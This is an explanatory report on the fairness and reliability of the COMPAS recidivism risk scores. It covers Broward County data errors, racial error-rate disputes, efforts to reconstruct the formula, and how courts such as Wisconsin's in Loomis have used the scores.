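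The final diagram has no direct or indirect path from race to the score, so both of those effects are exactly zero. COMPAS therefore passes a well-known causal test, counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's race would not change the score. But the spurious effect of race is between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, and Rho and colleagues regard this as evidence of racial bias, because an algorithm could infer something like a person's postcode and use it against Black defendants.

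The range adds little to what the data already showed. When the direct and indirect effects are zero, the spurious effect equals the plain difference between the groups. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than everyone else to score above 5, and the range surrounds that figure. The range does not show how much of the gap comes from unfair treatment.

The zeros also depend on the diagram, which leaves out any influence of race on criminal records, although Rho and colleagues' introductory example includes a judge whose racial bias affects a defendant's record. They acknowledge that a different diagram could change the findings. For age and sex, where their diagrams allow more routes, most of the ranges are too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

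These two studies used the same county's scores and reached opposite conclusions about whether race changes them, mainly because they made different assumptions. Even a firm causal estimate could not settle whether a court should hold the effects of discrimination against a defendant. If discrimination in hiring leaves a Black man unemployed, and unemployment raises both his score and his real risk of rearrest, then race has affected his score, but the score may still be an accurate prediction.

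### The score and what officials do with it

Hedden's defence of calibration applies to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. He accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and that the right response may be to use different cutoffs for different groups or to change the conditions that produce the risk. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still object to Broward County's use of a single cutoff.

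Changing what happens to defendants labeled high-risk may do more good than changing how they are labeled. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising high-risk defendants in the community instead of jailing them, which makes each false alarm less harmful. They also suggest raising the cutoff for everyone, or collecting better data to reduce errors for both Black and white defendants.

Which group the errors harm more can depend on what a higher-risk label leads to. If it leads to jail, the errors harm people who were labelled higher risk but would not have been rearrested, and in Broward County this happened more often to Black defendants. If it leads to a useful place in a treatment programme, the errors harm people who needed a place and did not get one. In Broward County, white defendants who were later rearrested would have missed out more often than Black ones, because they were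 more often labelled lower risk.

Huq (2019) would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification instead of by an abstract definition of fairness. This test counts the label's effects, including harm to families and neighbourhoods that no error rate includes. These effects are also much harder to measure, and two years of rearrest records are not enough to measure them.

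## How reliable are the Broward data?

The Broward data support ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates. But they overstate how often people were rearrested, and they record arrests, not offences. They are also the main evidence in disputes over what drives the scores and whether COMPAS predicts better than untrained people do.

### The two-year error

Barenstein found the mistake by sorting the 7,214 people in ProPublica's general sample by the date of their assessment. People assessed after 1 April 2014 could not have two full years of follow-up before the records ended, so they were included in the sample only if they had been rearrested.

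| Date of assessment | Share rearrested within two years |
|---|---|
| January to March 2013 | 38.4% |
| April 2013 to March 2014 | about 35% in each quarter |
| April to June 2014 | 99.1% |
| July to December 2014 | 100% |

Barenstein removed the 998 people assessed after 1 April 2014, all of whom had been rearrested. This left 6,216 people and lowered the rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica had kept 44% more rearrested people than it should have.

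Two checks support the lower figure. A survival analysis of all 10,331 people with usable records puts the two-year rearrest rate at 34%. Barenstein also tried an earlier end date, 15 January 2014, and got a rate of 36.3%. Barenstein chose the earlier date because ProPublica had dropped people without a rearrest who spent a long time in custody, and many of them had been assessed shortly before April.

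The correction changes some of the published figures much more than others.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

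The false positive rates are identical because they depend only on people without a rearrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rates barely change because 62% of the rearrested people who were removed had a higher-risk label, close to the 63% among those who stayed. The predictive values change because they depend on the share of people who were rearrested, which was too high in the original sample.

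The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but weakens the vendor's. The gap in positive predictive value grows from 4 percentage points in the original sample, which could just about have been due to chance, to 6 in the corrected one. If the true values were equal, a gap of at least 6 points would arise by chance in the corrected sample less than 1% of the time.

Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and the researchers who plotted rearrest rates at each decile all analysed the same files without noticing the problem. Barenstein redrew several of their charts and found that the comparisons between groups looked much the same but that the original rearrest rates were too high. People with a rearrest begin to outnumber people without one at a score of about 5.3 in the original data and about 6.9 in the corrected data. Most people with a 5 or a 6 therefore had no rearrest,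 although ProPublica's cutoff counts them as higher risk.

### Wrong matches and missing people

ProPublica matched records by name and date of birth, then checked a random sample of 400 cases for wrong matches. It found 15, an error rate of 3.75%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people would have somebody else's record or lack part of their own. If the wrong matches are random, they make the score look slightly less accurate than it is. The error rate is for all defendants combined, so it doesn't show whether wrong matches were more common for Black or white defendants.

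Barenstein also could not tell whether an arrest in another state would appear in the data, or what happened to the records of people who died. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, so everybody appears at least a year older than when they were scored. Some people who were under 25 at the time therefore fall into the 25-to-45 group in ProPublica's regression.

### Arrests and offences

Even perfect records would show only whom the police arrested. This matters for the dispute over racial bias if the police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same conduct.

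Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, half have a 20% chance of reoffending and half have a 60% chance. The police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% of the reoffenders in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half: reoffend | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Lower-risk half: rearrested | 75 (15%) | 50 (10%) |
| Higher-risk half: reoffend | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
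| Higher-risk half: rearrested | 225 (45%) | 150 (30%) |

A score calibrated to rearrest must assign a 45% risk to the higher-risk half of group A and 30% to the higher-risk half of group B. An agency that detains everyone scored above 40% will detain 500 people from group A and nobody from group B. This result is unfair to group A even though every score is accurate as a prediction of rearrest.

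If the tool ignores group membership and gives both higher-risk halves the same score, the score matches their conduct but would fail a calibration test, because 45% of group A and 30% of group B are rearrested. An auditor would conclude that the score is too low for group A, and raising it for that group would create the bias.

In the Broward data, Black defendants were rearrested two to three percentage points more often than white defendants with the same score, which suggests that the scores slightly understated their risk. But this gap could arise even if both groups reoffended equally often. If 50% of white defendants and 52.5% of Black defendants with some score were rearrested, the police would need to be only 5% more likely to arrest a Black reoffender than a white one. With any larger disparity in arrests, the scores would overstate Black defendants' risk.

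The size of the disparity seems to depend on the offence:

- **Drugs:** The gap is large. By the figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, the police make nearly three times as many drug arrests per Black drug user as per other user. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), quote an estimate that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. That estimate compares whole populations, so it does not separate policing from conduct.
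- **Other minor offences:** The statistician Sharad Goel says in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that rearrest for low-level crime depends on where the police patrol, and that patrols are concentrated in minority neighbourhoods. He gives no figure.
- **Violence:** The gap is probably smaller, although the two sides cite conflicting research. The studies that found no gap rely on victims' reports, and victims can describe only offenders they saw.

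These figures have limits. The arrest counts include drug sellers as well as users, national figures may not hold in Broward County, and the general population may not resemble people who already have a criminal case. The evidence still gives reason to distrust the general score's calibration as a guide to offending, because the outcome it predicts includes drug charges and misdemeanours, but it is too weak to show how much anyone should adjust the scores.

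### What drives the scores?

Northpointe does not publish the full formula, so Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct it from the Broward scores, starting with age. Northpointe's published equation for the violent scale multiplies age by a fixed weight, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. The scores of people with no record and the least risky answers should differ only because of age. If the equation is right, the lowest raw scores at each age should lie on a straight line.

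The lowest violent scores at each age lie on a curve, falling by about 0.2 raw points a year until age 22, by 0.07 until the mid-thirties, and by less than 0.03 after 48. On this curve, an 18-year-old with no record has a raw score of about −1.9 and a 30-year-old with no record about −3.2. By the national cut points, the 18-year-old is in decile 5, which Northpointe labels Medium, and the 30-year-old is in decile 1. The curve is based on only 92 people, and Broward's norm group may have different cut points, but the bend is clear.

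Age matters for the racial gap because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 at assessment compared with 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Both gaps were about half the size of COMPAS's. A simple rule based on age and prior offences had gaps as large as COMPAS's.

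They also criticised the regression behind ProPublica's "45 percent more likely". ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups, so if Black defendants were younger within each group, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race. This is a good objection, and the 45% is probably too high, though the objection doesn't show by how much.

Their stronger claim is that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. To test it, they subtracted the age curve from each score and trained models to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. For the general score, it reduced the linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 raw points.

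The fall in typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 can reflect a sizeable average difference between two groups, because individual scores vary a lot. For groups of equal size, it corresponds to an average gap of roughly 0.2 raw points, the width of a whole decile in the upper half of the general scale. The gap need not come from race itself, since the groups may also differ in their questionnaire answers about drugs, work and education, which the public data lack.

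Rudin and colleagues also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores. They list people with long records and very low violent recidivism scores. One person in decile 1 had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Northpointe's example of the 51-year-old man shows that age can lower the score of someone with a long record, but he was in decile 3. Rudin and colleagues suspect errors in the inputs, though they cannot confirm this without the formula.

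The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 100 questions, so even a 1% error rate would put mistakes on most people's forms. Most of those mistakes would not affect the risk scores. The general recidivism scale uses 25 items, so a 1% error rate would give about 22% of people at least one wrong answer among them.

### The vendor's reply and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. They said that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in a guide for practitioners for a complete technical account, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They also raised two objections to the method:

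- The models that supposedly left out age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to it.
- COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges.

Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the "informal description" was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily read it as they had. They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, and the reply contains no defence of the straight line. They also said they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

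The objection about arrests was more serious. When they recalculated criminal history from arrests, its relationship with the general score became somewhat clearer, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. Their original finding that criminal history matters little is therefore doubtful.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not, and added that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. Anyone can check either side's argument about age by plotting the Broward scores, but only Northpointe can confirm the rest of the formula.

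### Can untrained people do as well?

In Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), online participants each judged 50 Broward defendants and predicted recidivism almost as accurately as COMPAS (62% against 65%). A linear model using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid also reported that COMPAS was no fairer than the participants. Dressel told Popular Science (*Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*) that the unequal error rates most likely arose because Black people are more likely to have prior convictions. This explanation fits the finding that a rule based on age and priors produces the same gaps.

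Equivant, the vendor, replied that the two-input model had probably been tested on the same people it was built from, which makes a model look better than it is. This objection is weak because a model with only two inputs, built from thousands of people, has little room to overfit. Equivant also argued that equal accuracy counts in favour of COMPAS, because an AUC of about 0.70 is an accepted standard for such tools. That does not explain why an agency should pay for a proprietary tool when a two-input formula performs as well.

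Holsinger and colleagues argued that the experiment made the task too easy. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all strong predictors of rearrest, whereas a judge has to pick these out of a long file. Participants also learned after each guess whether they were right. Holsinger and colleagues added that the task's title, "Predicting Crime", may have attracted people with some expertise, and that a $5 bonus for accuracy may have led others to look up the best predictors. They offered no evidence for either suspicion. Their points about selected facts and feedback are stronger because researchers could test them.

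Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), with 645 participants who made 32,250 predictions. Some participants received feedback and others did not. The study also covered violent rearrest in Broward County and two datasets from states that use another risk tool, the LSI-R. For any rearrest in Broward County, participants were 64% accurate with feedback and 62% without, nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid's.

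In other comparisons, the algorithms were more accurate than the participants. For violent rearrest, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare violent rearrest was. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time, so COMPAS's accuracy is not impressive in itself.

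The rankings are a better comparison. In one LSI-R dataset, 9% of people were later sent back to prison. When participants had detailed descriptions but no feedback, the half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by a statistical model the researchers built. The extra detail improved the model's ranking but hardly improved the participants'.

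Farid responded in Scientific American that judges and probation officers build up knowledge of people over the years, so feedback is less unrealistic than the critics say. Dressel said that even the better figures, 65% for COMPAS and about 70% for the LSI-R, are too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks before trial.

The Dressel and Farid result therefore holds for predicting any rearrest in the Broward data, where a few strong predictors provide most of the available information, but it does not show that people generally predict as well as algorithms. Dressel and Farid's criticism of COMPAS is harder to dismiss, because Lin and colleagues' simple model, using the same few facts that participants saw, was right 68% of the time.

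### Do other data show the same pattern?

The unequal error rates also appear in data from outside Broward County, with smaller gaps. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on records of people released on parole in Georgia. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published the records in 2021. The paper gives the number of records as 250,000, but its tables add up to 25,750, of which 14,801 are for Black people and 10,949 for white people.

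Joshi calls a prediction of no reoffending the "positive" result, so his false negatives are what COMPAS studies call false positives. The table converts his results to that usage, and its last row gives COMPAS's figures from ProPublica's original sample.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate: Black minus white | False negative rate: white minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.6% | 4.2 points | −0.1 points |
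| Linear discriminant analysis | 71.5% | 7.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Random forest | 72.2% | 8.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Gradient boosting | 73.7% | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |
| COMPAS in Broward County | 65.4% | 21.4 points | 19.7 points |

In all four models, Black people who did not reoffend were more likely than white people who did not reoffend to be predicted to reoffend. The predictive values for the two groups differed by five points or less. Unlike COMPAS, the models could use race as an input, but when Joshi switched only the recorded race, few predictions changed, and in two of the models recording a person as Black tended to lower the predicted risk. The gap among people who did not reoffend must therefore come from the other inputs, such as prior arrests.

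Joshi's tests greatly overstate the statistical significance of his results. He split the data into 250 parts and compared the averages for each part. For the random forest's gap in low-risk predictions, he reports a test statistic of 112, but an ordinary comparison using the counts in his tables gives about 10. The gaps in false positive rates are large enough to remain significant after this correction, but gaps of one or two points may be due to chance.

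The study is good evidence that the pattern of errors is not limited to Broward County or to Northpointe's formula. It doesn't show how COMPAS itself performs elsewhere, because Joshi built new models. It also shares the main weakness of the Broward data, which is that the outcomes depend on whom the authorities catch.

### Should researchers use the data as a benchmark?

The Broward file has become one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness, where it serves as a benchmark for comparing new methods. Many researchers used ProPublica's two-year file as it was, including the 998 people who should not have been in it. The uncorrected tables were still in use six years after Barenstein's paper, when Rodà built a university lesson on them in *The COMPAS case* (2025).

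Bao and colleagues objected to the practice in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that criminal justice data are not neutral, because they come from noisy measurements, individual judgements and local circumstances. Computer scientists who ignore this may build other people's value judgements into their work. Choosing rearrest as the outcome, for example, treats police decisions as the truth about who offended. A method that makes predictions fairer when measured against rearrests may make them less fair when measured against what people actually did, as in the example of groups A and B.

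Bao and colleagues also doubt that results on such a file show much about what would happen in court. A judge can ignore a score, and a score can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Barenstein cites research by Bo Cowgill, who found that scores in the Broward data influenced bail decisions and that longer detention affected whether people reoffended. A researcher who replaces the COMPAS score with a fairer one but keeps the recorded outcomes is therefore assuming that the new score would not have changed how long anyone spent in jail.

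These objections are serious for any paper that cites good results on the Broward file as evidence that its method would make courts fairer. They matter less for a narrower question, such as whether Black defendants who were never rearrested were mislabeled more often, because the scores in the file are the ones the county gave real people.

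## What do courts do with the scores?

Judges and other officials use COMPAS scores as advice when they decide on bail, sentences, supervision and parole, but they don't have to follow the scores. In Broward County, the score goes to the judge who decides on release before trial. Angwin and colleagues report that the sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 instead of building another jail, hoping to find defendants who were low enough risk to go home on bail. The county does not use the scores at sentencing, but Wisconsin and judges in nearly all New York counties do.

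Some states require judges to consider a risk assessment, but not to follow it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites a Kentucky statute that requires sentencing judges to consider one, and a Washington statute that requires it when one is available. These laws cover risk tools in general, not COMPAS in particular.

### Paul Zilly's sentence

It is usually hard to tell whether a score changed a sentence, because judges give several reasons. In Paul Zilly's case, however, the judge said how much difference the score made.

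Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker with a methamphetamine habit, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County, Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. At the hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly at high risk of violence and medium risk of general recidivism. He said the results were "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal, and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

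A public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and did not like the idea of a decision resting on it alone. In November 2013, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS, which suggests the score had added six months. The score does not fully explain his departure from the plea deal, because 18 months in prison is still harsher than a year in jail.

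### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis took the same complaint to Wisconsin's highest court. The state charged him as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still weigh the dismissed charges at sentencing.

Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. Judge Scott Horne nevertheless cited them when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. The sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. (Angwin and colleagues give eight and a half years in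 prison.)

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He made three arguments that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

**The formula is secret.** Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not check his score because Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret. He relied on a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as his judge and could have corrected any mistakes in the 21 questions and answers it listed, which included his 12 earlier arrests.

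This reply covers the inputs but not the calculation. Without seeing the formula, a defendant cannot tell whether a wrong answer changed the score, or show that the formula weighs correct answers badly. For the same reason, Rudin and colleagues could not explain some of the very low scores in Broward County.

The score describes a group, but Loomis argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own conduct and character. The court agreed that basing a sentence on the score alone would raise a due process problem, but thought that the score simply gives more information to a judge who weighs it with everything else.

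**The score uses gender.** The two sides could not agree on how it does so, because the formula is secret. Loomis thought being male counted as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS asks everyone the same questions and then compares men with men and women with women. The court accepted the use of gender either way, reasoning that men reoffend more often and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes.

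If the state described COMPAS correctly, that reasoning is weak. Ranking women only against other women removes the difference in risk between the sexes from the decile score. A woman in decile 8 is high-risk compared with other women, but she is probably less likely to be rearrested than a man in decile 8. Flores and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Broward County.

### What the court allowed

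On 13 July 2016, the court upheld the sentence without dissent. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply to a defendant on the borderline between probation and prison. The court said a score may help to divert low-risk people from prison and to assess whether someone can be supervised safely. But if a judge finds that supervising a borderline defendant would be unsafe, the judge has in effect chosen prison.

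The court also required every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores, on the ground that COMPAS is proprietary.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
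- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments to use in treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about race is based on ProPublica's findings, which had appeared seven weeks earlier, and on other studies. The court gave judges no guidance on how to respond to it, such as whether to lower every Black defendant's score a little or ignore the scores altogether. The warning about the national sample was already partly out of date, because Wisconsin had begun comparing new assessments with its own population in January 2016. The court said the warnings should change as new evidence arrived.

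The new rules did not help Loomis. Horne had told a hearing after the sentencing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". At sentencing, however, Horne had listed the risk assessment among his reasons for thinking Loomis "extremely high risk to re-offend". Both outcomes depended on the judge's account of what he would have done without the score. Babler said the score had mattered and shortened the sentence, while Horne said it had not mattered. An appeal court can do little to test such a statement, so the rule depends heavily on judges knowing and admitting what influenced them.

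Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also said the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The majority had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over her dissent.

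### What the court left undecided

The court accepted a secret formula for a score that was one factor among several. It left open what due process would require if a secret score decided the outcome. Loomis challenged only the risk scores, and only their use at sentencing, so the decision does not settle whether courts may use secret formulas elsewhere. The court also did not order Northpointe to disclose the formula or say when a defendant could demand it.

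The court also declined to consider whether COMPAS would pass the trial test for scientific evidence, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. It took no position on which validation studies were right. Loomis had not argued that the use of gender denied him equal protection, so the court did not rule on that either. The court addressed the racial disparity only by cautioning judges about it, and nobody asked it to decide whether unequal error rates make the scores unlawful.

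The United States Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so the decision binds only Wisconsin courts.

### Newer rules

In 2019, Idaho passed a law that opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection. Defendants there may review the calculations behind their own scores, and developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Loomis wanted this access, but his complaint concerned sentencing, while the Idaho law covers pretrial tools.

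A 2025 Virginia statute on tools based on artificial intelligence requires a human decision-maker to take part in every decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. It also lets the parties challenge a tool's prediction by any objection that the law otherwise permits. This changes little for a tool like COMPAS, because an official already makes the decision, and the harder problem is how much weight that official gives the score.

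The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. The Act allows tools that predict reoffending on a broader basis, but classes them as high-risk and sets conditions for their use. How the Act would treat COMPAS depends on whether its predictions count as based "solely" on profiling. The software computes its score from a criminal record and a questionnaire, which looks like profiling, but the judge who reads the score also knows the facts of the case.

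### Do judges in Broward County follow COMPAS?

Evidence on how courts use the scores is limited. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of Broward's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica that the scores had helped when he was new but that he had not relied on them "in a couple years". Angwin and colleagues found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but noted that the scores might not be the cause, since these people may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. Cowgill found better evidence that the scores influenced bail decisions in the county.

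*Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) calculates what would happen if judges jailed everyone at or above a given decile score. Its title suggests an answer to how courts use the scores, but the study does not test this. It uses data on 5,759 Broward defendants, with 1,440 set aside for testing. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Cutoff | Jailed, no new offence recorded | Released, new offence recorded | Correct decisions |
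|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 | 55% |
| 7 | 239 | 275 | 64% |

At a cutoff of 4, the rule would jail more people who don't reoffend than people who do. Engel and colleagues call this a bias against defendants that is hidden in the software. They argue that the balance between jailing harmless people and releasing dangerous ones is a political choice, which legislators should make openly.

Their demand for openness is reasonable, and a judge who knew the figures in the table would understand a score of 4 much better. The charge of bias is weaker, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious and depends on a cutoff that the judge chooses. Northpointe labels a 4 as Low. The data also cover new offences over two years, whereas a judge setting bail is concerned with the months before trial.

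Engel and colleagues then trained a model to predict when a decision based on the score would be wrong, and to correct it. On average, the corrected decisions released 761 of the 926 people without a new offence but jailed only 201 of the 514 with one. Overall, 67% of the corrected decisions were right, compared with 64% if everybody had been released. The correction reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants but did not close the gap between them.

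### Do judges follow other tools?

Researchers have better evidence from two states that use tools other than COMPAS. It shows how judges respond to a risk score, but judges may respond differently to COMPAS.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. The state's own checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and judges heard only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (13 points or fewer). Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason such as "flight risk".

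The scoring did not change, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. In low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail rose from a base of 31% by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. A comparison limited to cases near the cutoff, which accounts for some judges not having looked at the risk levels before the law, gives an increase of 30–40%.

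Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, when the released person fails to appear or is arrested. If the legislature recommended release, it shares the blame. This explanation fits the data, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame directly. Judges also kept much of their independence. Even after the increase, they set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it.

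Among defendants at low or moderate risk, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received such release at similar rates. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because more of them were rated high-risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

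Most of the difference arose between judges rather than within each judge's decisions. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for both Black and white defendants. No audit of the Kentucky scores would have revealed this, because people with identical scores were treated differently depending on where they were arrested.

Virginia has given judges a risk assessment for people convicted of nonviolent felonies since 2002. In 2014, judges using it sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison. But Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration from the tool. Growth in the state's prison population had slowed from 31% in the decade before 2005 to 5% between 2005 and 2014, probably for other reasons. Judges did change their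 sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing reoffending.

### Thresholds, advice and fixed places

In the documented uses of COMPAS, officials compare the scores with a threshold or treat them as advice. Wisconsin directs services to people at moderate risk and above, and Broward's judges consider one defendant at a time. Neither is known to rank people by score to fill a fixed number of places. Albright notes that bail does not work that way, because a judge can release as many or as few people as seems right.

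Mark Boessenecker, a judge in Napa County, California, told ProPublica that the county had too few good treatment programmes to waste a place on someone who did not need it. His probation department uses risk assessments to suggest a plan for each person, but this does not produce a ranked list. Albright gives an example of ranking from outside the courts. American housing programmes for homeless people assess how vulnerable each applicant is and offer the available homes in that order.

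## What happens when people are ranked by the scores?

A ranking matters when an official has a fixed number of places and sorts people to fill them, as the American housing programmes do. Researchers call this top-k selection, where k is the number of places. There is no documented case of an agency using COMPAS this way, but the Broward scores show who would get the places if one did.

### Fixed places instead of a fixed cutoff

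The labels use fixed score cutoffs, so the number of people with each label varies. A defendant with a score of 4 is labeled Low however many others have a 4. Top-k selection picks a fixed number of people, so its cutoff depends on the scores in the group.

In ProPublica's regression sample, 970 of the 5,278 Black and white defendants have a score of 1, and 667 have a 2. If a county had 1,000 places for its lowest-risk defendants, everyone with a 1 and 30 people with a 2 would get a place. If there were twice as many defendants with the same mix of scores, 1,940 people would have a 1, and almost half of them would miss out although nothing about them had changed.

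A judge can label any number of people low risk, but when people are ranked for a limited number of places, giving one person a place means refusing another. Decile scores are also usually too coarse to determine who gets a place. With 300 places, the county would have to choose among 970 people with the same score, using raw scores, some other criterion or a lottery.

The racial make-up of the people selected depends heavily on how many places there are. These figures come from the counts at each decile in the regression sample, which is 60% Black.

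| Scores selected | People selected | Black share of them | Black defendants selected | White defendants selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 38% | 11% | 29% |
| 1–2 | 1,637 | 43% | 22% | 44% |
| 1–4 | 2,753 | 49% | 42% | 67% |
| 5–10 | 2,525 | 72% | 58% | 33% |
| 8–10 | 1,068 | 79% | 27% | 11% |
| 10 | 277 | 82% | 7% | 2% |

When people are selected by their scores, the racial disparity grows as the number of places shrinks. White defendants are 1.6 times as likely as Black defendants to score between 1 and 4, but 2.5 times as likely to score 1. Black defendants are 1.7 times as likely as white defendants to score 5 or more, and three times as likely to score 10.

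This happens with most scores, even when the difference between groups is modest. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If the cutoff is at the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 31% of the other are above it, a ratio of 1.6. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above that average, the shares are 16% and 7%, a ratio of 2.4. At two standard deviations above, they are 2.3% and 0.6%, a ratio of 3.7. The gap in percentage points shrinks towards the ends because few people from either group score there, but the ratio grows.

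### A benefit for the lowest scores

Suppose everyone with a score of 1 gets a benefit, such as release without supervision. Northpointe's tables of error rates, which cover ProPublica's larger sample of 6,150 Black and white defendants, are enough to work out who would get it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a score of 1 | 11% | 28% |
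| Number who get the benefit | about 400 | about 685 |
| Of these, not rearrested | 77% | 79% |
| Of everyone not rearrested, share who get the benefit | 17% | 36% |

Black defendants make up 60% of the pool but only about 37% of the people who get the benefit. The difference in rearrest rates explains only a small part of this gap, because Black defendants are 55% of the people who were not rearrested. If the 1,085 places had gone out in that proportion, almost 200 more Black defendants would have received one.

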